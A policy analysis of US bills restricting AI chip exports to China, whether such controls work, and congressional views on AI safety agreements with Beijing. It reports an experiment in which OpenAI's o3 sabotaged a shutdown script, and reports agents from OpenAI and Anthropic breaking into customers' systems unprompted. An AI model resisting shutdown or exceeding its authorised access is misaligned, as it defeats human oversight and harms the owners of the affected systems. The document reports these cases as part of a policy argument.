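The bill's review of lesser chips is weaker than it looks, because Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to stop a license, and the president could veto it. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, points out that the law on arms sales has worked this way for 50 years. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions under it, and none has ultimately blocked a sale. Having to notify Congress does at least make officials defend a sale in public. The ban on the best chips is stronger, but it is guaranteed for only 18 months, whereas Banks had said he hoped the United States would "never send" China its AI chips.

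Cotton's bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including software location checks and periodic on-site audits, and gives it up to a year to impose them. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the "periodic" audits in the House text need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler could move the chips before the auditor arrives.

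Ricketts's bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. Negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China, so a company such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML could still service them with American permission. That concession matters because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance and spare parts. The Dutch government still called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

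The GAIN AI Act shows how these efforts can fail. The Senate passed it, but negotiators removed it from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Senator Jim Banks now presents OVERWATCH as building on it, and his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) adds that the administration put its core principles into a January 2026 rule on H200 sales. Semafor reported in August that the White House also opposed this year's three bills.

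The remote-access rule is the only item in the table already in force. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2 research note, describes how the rule closes the cloud-rental loophole, adds license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and tightens Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. But hawks have good reason to want a statute, because an administration can withdraw a rule. The Trump administration undid a remote-access restriction that the Biden administration had issued in its last days.

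### Do the controls work?

The best evidence for export controls comes from chipmaking. Since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, out of China. Feith credits this with keeping China from making frontier chips at scale. Chinese developers complain of shortages. Khawam reports that at a Beijing summit in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at no more than 20 percent, mainly because of a shortage of compute.

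The evidence on models is less favorable to the hawks, because a huge American advantage in compute seems to have produced a lead of only months. USCC's "Two Loops" paper of March 2026 compares the largest training runs of 2025 for which it had public figures. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, roughly 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 or so that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Yet in January 2026 Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index of benchmarks, at a quarter of the price. A composite index can hide weaknesses, and in April Mahmood still put the overall American lead at about seven months.

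Distillation may explain part of this. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee, dated November 20, 2026, found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, compute matters as much as Feith thinks, but Chinese labs are getting some of its benefits through American models, which a chip ban does little to prevent. The package Feith urged senators to pass included a separate bill on model theft, but that bill is not among the three bound for the defense bill.

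China also has far more compute than its own factories could supply. Rhodium puts the compute installed in the United States at about six times what Chinese firms can use. That gap is much smaller than the one between American and Huawei production, partly because it compares installed stock rather than a year's output, but also because Chinese firms use so many American chips. Feith cites a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, though the range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

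Other chips arrive legally. The January 2026 rule let Nvidia apply to sell China H200s, up to half the number it sells in the United States. Khawam calculates that this could amount to nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make that year. Sales were small and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s there, partly because Beijing told companies to hold back. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

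Rhodium modeled what could happen next. In one scenario Trump strikes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent chips from the big American cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces strict controls on smuggling and remote access and cancels H200 licenses. Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how well China's own chip industry does:

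| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on rented chips | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave a bigger gap in both columns, but a much bigger one only if Chinese chipmaking stays weak. So by the end of the decade, controls on chipmaking tools matter at least as much as controls on chips. Feith calls equipment perhaps the most important export-control issue. Allies object most to equipment controls, and negotiators have already made concessions on them.

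Even perfectly enforced export controls would not prevent some Chinese gains. The Commission's staff made this point in the "Two Loops" paper, sixteen months after the Commission called for a race to AGI. The paper distinguishes a "digital loop", in which developers use chips to train better models, from a "physical loop", in which factories, robots and logistics networks use AI and generate data that improves it. Export controls mainly target the digital loop. A Chinese factory can run a small open model on modest hardware and collect data that no American lab has, so controls on training compute may not stop China from building an advantage in industry.

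American companies' use of Chinese models complicates the plan. The November House report found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models. Investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance. Chip controls may make it harder for China to train such models, but once a model is public, an American company can download it without buying anything that customs could stop. The report's recommendations therefore begin with building an American alternative.

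The Cold War is a fair guide to how well export controls are likely to work. American Action Forum recalls that the Western allies' controls delayed Soviet access to technology but did not prevent it. A delay could still be very valuable, depending on how the leading country uses the time.

### Industry's objections

Nvidia and its allies in government argue that controls will backfire. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, argued that it is better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to push China into building its own, because this earns revenue and gives Washington leverage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now makes the case more gently. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that Americans should always get the best chips first.

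Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it. Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, and it still seems to. Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor association told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better", which makes it hard to believe that sales would keep China dependent for long.

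But Feith's examples don't show that controls have no effect on China's effort. In Rhodium's figures, the gap in 2030 is 5 times whether there is a deal and a weak Chinese chip industry or strict controls and a strong one. If strict controls turned a weak industry into a strong one, the United States would have given up the revenue without widening the gap. The hawks have to answer that Chinese chipmakers lack tools and know-how rather than motivation. That is probably right, given how hard Beijing is already trying, but it's another reason the plan depends on the Dutch and the Japanese.

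Trade groups have a different complaint about Cotton's bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes a September letter warning that tracking would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". Foreign buyers may well dislike chips that report their location to an American company. But Nvidia has weakened this objection. On November 30 it announced that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. Three days later Huang conceded to the Banking Committee that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China and that no company can stop smuggling alone (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

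### Would a lead make AI safer?

A lead over China does not by itself make anyone's AI safe. If developers lose control of a powerful model, it matters little which country they trained it in. A developer with a rival close behind also has a reason to cut its testing short.

Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let someone shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg treat this as a reason to keep such technology from spreading, and then conclude that the United States should develop it by "going as quickly as possible". Denying chips to China doesn't stop an American model from resisting shutdown, and going faster leaves less time to fix the problem.

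A better answer is that a lead gives the United States room to be cautious, a view Rhodium attributes to Anthropic and many tech hawks. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors, and some think it dangerous enough to justify limits on the speed of AI development. In their view, the United States can accept such limits only if something also slows China. Export controls would then serve part of the purpose of a treaty without requiring China's consent.

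In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company held the model back from general release and gave selected defenders access first. In September, according to the November House report, an American developer found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anyone could download it and strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The American lead had given defenders a head start of about five months.

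That is a real benefit, and defenders can patch software in five months. But Anthropic continued its research while it delayed the release. By June it had newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, powerful enough that the administration restricted foreign access to them. Learning how to control a system that improves itself might take years, longer than a lead of five or seven months. A larger advantage in compute might extend the lead, though the record so far suggests that each extra month is hard to gain.

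Export controls also don't make American companies use the extra time to slow down, because a lab that pauses still loses ground first to other American labs. Slowing down would take a domestic rule or an agreement among the companies, and Congress's chip package provides neither.

Officials would also need to know how big the lead was, and to believe it. Someone who believes, as Michael Kuiken does, that China could surprise the United States at any time will never think the lead is large enough to allow a pause. Theft matters too, because a pause is no use if a rival copies the most advanced model while its developers are still testing it.

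The senators behind the chip bills disagree about what the US lead in AI is for. At the December 3 hearing, Scott called AI a race that the country could neither lose nor sit out (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, backs the same three bills but said in her opening statement that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence".

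## Do they oppose every kind of agreement with China?

Many China hawks don't oppose every kind of agreement with Beijing. Elizabeth Warren, who backs the chip bills, signed a letter in September 2026 asking Trump to negotiate an AI agreement with Xi Jinping. Jim Banks, who wants to keep the best American chips out of China, has not ruled out narrow engagement with Beijing.

People use the phrase "AI deal" for at least six different things. Two governments could hold talks, open a channel for reporting incidents, adopt the same standards for testing models, promise that humans will control certain military decisions, pause development together, or accept binding caps on training and let inspectors check compliance. A cap would limit what a country's companies can build, while talks commit it to little more than sending officials to a meeting, so someone who thinks a cap is reckless may see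 no harm in talks.

### Senator Banks's question

In May 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to five senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. He commended them for managing the new threats raised by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). He also asked in the letter (*AI Next Steps Letter*, 2026) how the government would assess "loss of control to AI systems themselves" and AI that automates AI research. WBIW's *Sen. Banks Urges Strong AI Oversight Amid China Competition* reports that he advised against a broad "grand bargain" with China and suggested a narrower range of issues.

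In the copy of his questions credited to the Office of Senator Banks, he asked which AI policies the United States would want to pursue unilaterally for its own security, but should also raise with Beijing "even if we knew they would cheat". This question is a useful way to sort the six kinds of agreement.

If the United States would do something anyway, it loses nothing when China breaks a promise to do the same. Suppose both countries promise to keep terrorists away from models that could help them make a pathogen. Guarding American models makes Americans safer even if China doesn't guard its own, and safer still if it does. A mutual pause is different because the United States would stop only if China did too, and could lose its lead if China cheated.

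Someone who shares all of the hawks' suspicions could therefore still accept some agreements. But the test excludes any agreement whose value depends on the other side's restraint, and arms control usually aims to secure that restraint. Banks asked for a list of policies, so his letter doesn't show which he would support.

### Who accepts what

| Kind of agreement | For it, or open to it | Against it, or doubtful |
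|---|---|---|
| Talks about AI | Sen. James Lankford (R-Okla.); Rep. James Walkinshaw (D-Va.); Sen. Andy Kim (D-N.J.) is "not opposed" | Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) is "very wary" |
| A channel for reporting incidents | 29 House Democrats led by Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs; the Trump administration, which agreed to one in September | Blumenthal's doubts about talks probably extend to this |
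| Shared testing standards | The same House Democrats; 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen | Trump, who does not want to work with Xi on governing AI |
| Human control of military decisions | Van Hollen's group; Trump, by Bessent's account | The Commission doubted in 2024 that China would accept firm military commitments |
| A mutual pause | Van Hollen's group asked Trump to consider one | Trump; Dodge and Hochberg |
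| Binding caps with inspection | Van Hollen's group wants a formal agreement with verification, but its call for standards is not a call for a cap | Dodge and Hochberg |

The table leaves out Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, who sponsored a chip bill, and David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who argues for export controls, because neither position by itself shows opposition to talks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute is suspicious of China's AI diplomacy but wants the United States to take part in it.

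Support for a treaty also appears in the conservative press. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure "a strong international agreement" with Xi, arguing that reckless competition makes humans more likely to lose control of AI.

### Rogue agents

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had broken into customers' systems without being instructed to. If an American agent broke into a Chinese water utility's systems, Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and might not be able to tell an accident from an attack. A channel for reporting incidents would let American officials explain what had happened and how to stop it.

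Walkinshaw said on November 5 that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do. DiMolfetta and Robles (2026), in *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*, report that he wants lasting dialogue with China on AI. His case for a shared interest assumes only that Beijing doesn't want to lose control of its own infrastructure, not that it is honest or friendly.

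A hawk could reply that Beijing has no objection to hacking water systems as such. In 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into US infrastructure networks, including water systems. So the shared interest covers only agents that disobey their owners, not those a government sends. China also has a poor record with hotlines. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel may fail when it matters most, but it requires very little and easily passes Banks's test.

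### Wanting both chip controls and a deal

On September 23, 2026, the day before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer held a news conference with Warren and Kim to demand votes on chip controls. Schumer wanted Trump to "draw a hard line", Roll Call reported. Van Hollen's group sent its letter seeking an AI safety pact with China the same day. *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, names five of the letter's 17 signers, including Warren.

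The senators asked for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They cited the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent and wanted Congress to keep working on domestic safeguards in the meantime.

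Van Hollen, Warren and Ben Ray Luján had also signed a November 2025 letter attacking the administration for suspending the export rule on companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, according to *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. So at least three senators have signed in support of both tight export controls and an AI agreement. Schumer and Kim signed the 2025 letter but are not among the five 2026 signers IANS named.

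In the House, Meeks, Bera and Jacobs sent their letter on September 18. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) lists their aims as shared standards and "red lines", a crisis channel, limits on the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between researchers. All three lawmakers sit on the committee that approved the House version of Cotton's chip-tracking bill without a dissenting vote.

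Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, is a similar case. He wrote a resolution on keeping advanced chips from China, which Cotton co-sponsored, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). In May 2026 he and nine other Senate Foreign Relations Democrats called dialogue with Beijing "important to maintain". However, they meant dialogue in general, and they thought Trump had gained nothing from it.

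Hawks can consistently support both chip controls and an AI safety agreement with China. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years when Washington and Moscow negotiated missile limits. The difficulty is getting Beijing to agree. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Chip controls make that suspicion harder to dispel.

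### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of AI safety talks, after a halt of about two years. Bessent said the talks would cover "best practices" for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. When Semafor asked senators about the plan, their answers didn't follow party lines. Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

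Former officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) expected Washington to also learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Blumenthal and these officials could both be right. Officials can discuss what they fear from AI without revealing how to build it, so Blumenthal's worry is more serious for joint testing of models than for ordinary meetings.

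Before the three-day September summit, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, rejected the suggestion that Trump might concede too much, according to IANS's *US: Republican senator rejects China 'sellout' charge* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that on September 26 the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, but no major breakthroughs.

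Senators began reacting before the announcement. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the two leaders for working constructively and added that the United States must keep its lead in AI. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused Trump of "giving away the store", but his complaints in IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) are about security and trade, not the AI talks.

On the same Saturday, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". Asked about cooperation with China, he said "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he again said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported this on October 2, and also reported that the leaders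 of six American technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on AI.

Trump had not necessarily reversed himself. He explained that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", treating cooperation as sharing technology, which reporting an accident doesn't require. His remarks do seem to rule out a pause, and probably shared rules for developing AI. Gold (2026) noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

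House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument on September 28. "We do not need a moratorium," he said, because "we'll lose the race to China", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Johnson was discussing American regulation, and his argument is a good reason not to stop alone, but it is a reason to reject a mutual pause only if China would cheat.

On November 10, before Trump left to meet Xi again in Shenzhen, John Moolenaar was asked what he would advise. He answered that Trump "doesn't need a 'deal'", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation* (2026). He thought it was good that the president was fostering a relationship, but he saw "real limits" to dialogue because the Party would happily keep talking and "just keep doing their thing". He preferred that Trump build relationships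 with like-minded allies.

Moolenaar was giving advice about the whole trip and did not mention AI. In a television interview that month, released as the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), he called conversations about nuclear risk important but predicted that they would produce no agreements. Neither remark shows what he would think of an AI treaty with inspections.

Moolenaar's warning is most persuasive if Washington softens its export controls to keep a dialogue going. The 2025 suspension of the rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms came close to this. Thorbecke wants negotiators to keep AI safety talks separate from the rest of the economic contest, which would address much of Moolenaar's concern but require discipline from two governments used to trading one issue for another.

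In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement.

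As Bessent described it, the promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since even an officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets in a minute counts as "involved" in the decision.

Hawks in Congress went on working on technology controls, which did not require them to take a position on the guardrails.

### Deferring to Trump

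Republicans have often deferred to Trump on China, so it is hard to know how many have a settled view of AI talks. TikTok is the clearest example of this deference. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. When the deadline arrived in January 2025, Cotton and Ricketts said there was no legal basis for extending it. Trump extended it anyway, several times, and Congress did nothing to enforce the law.

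In September 2026 Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, criticized Republican senators for blocking his resolution condemning China's intimidation of critics abroad, while Xi was in the country. The resolution had bipartisan sponsors and had already advanced from committee. Moolenaar was milder in a November interview. He asked why the Commerce Department had not updated its blacklist for a year and how far Nvidia's chief executive had influenced it, but he credited Trump with banning sales of the most advanced chips.

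Republicans do not always defer to Trump on China. Tim Scott, Lankford and several others signed a letter asking him to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, agreed to put Cotton's chip bill into the defense bill despite White House opposition.

Republicans who want to follow Trump on AI diplomacy have little to guide them. Trump agreed to an incident channel and rejected cooperation with China on the same day, so a senator could support either position and still agree with him.

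Their views would matter more for a binding limit. A president can hold talks or open a hotline without a vote in Congress, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if everyone is present. The 17 senators who asked Trump to consider a pause are about a quarter of that number. A president can instead ask both chambers for a simple majority, as Richard Nixon did with the 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles. Trump would probably find Republican votes more easily than a Democratic president would, whichever route he took.
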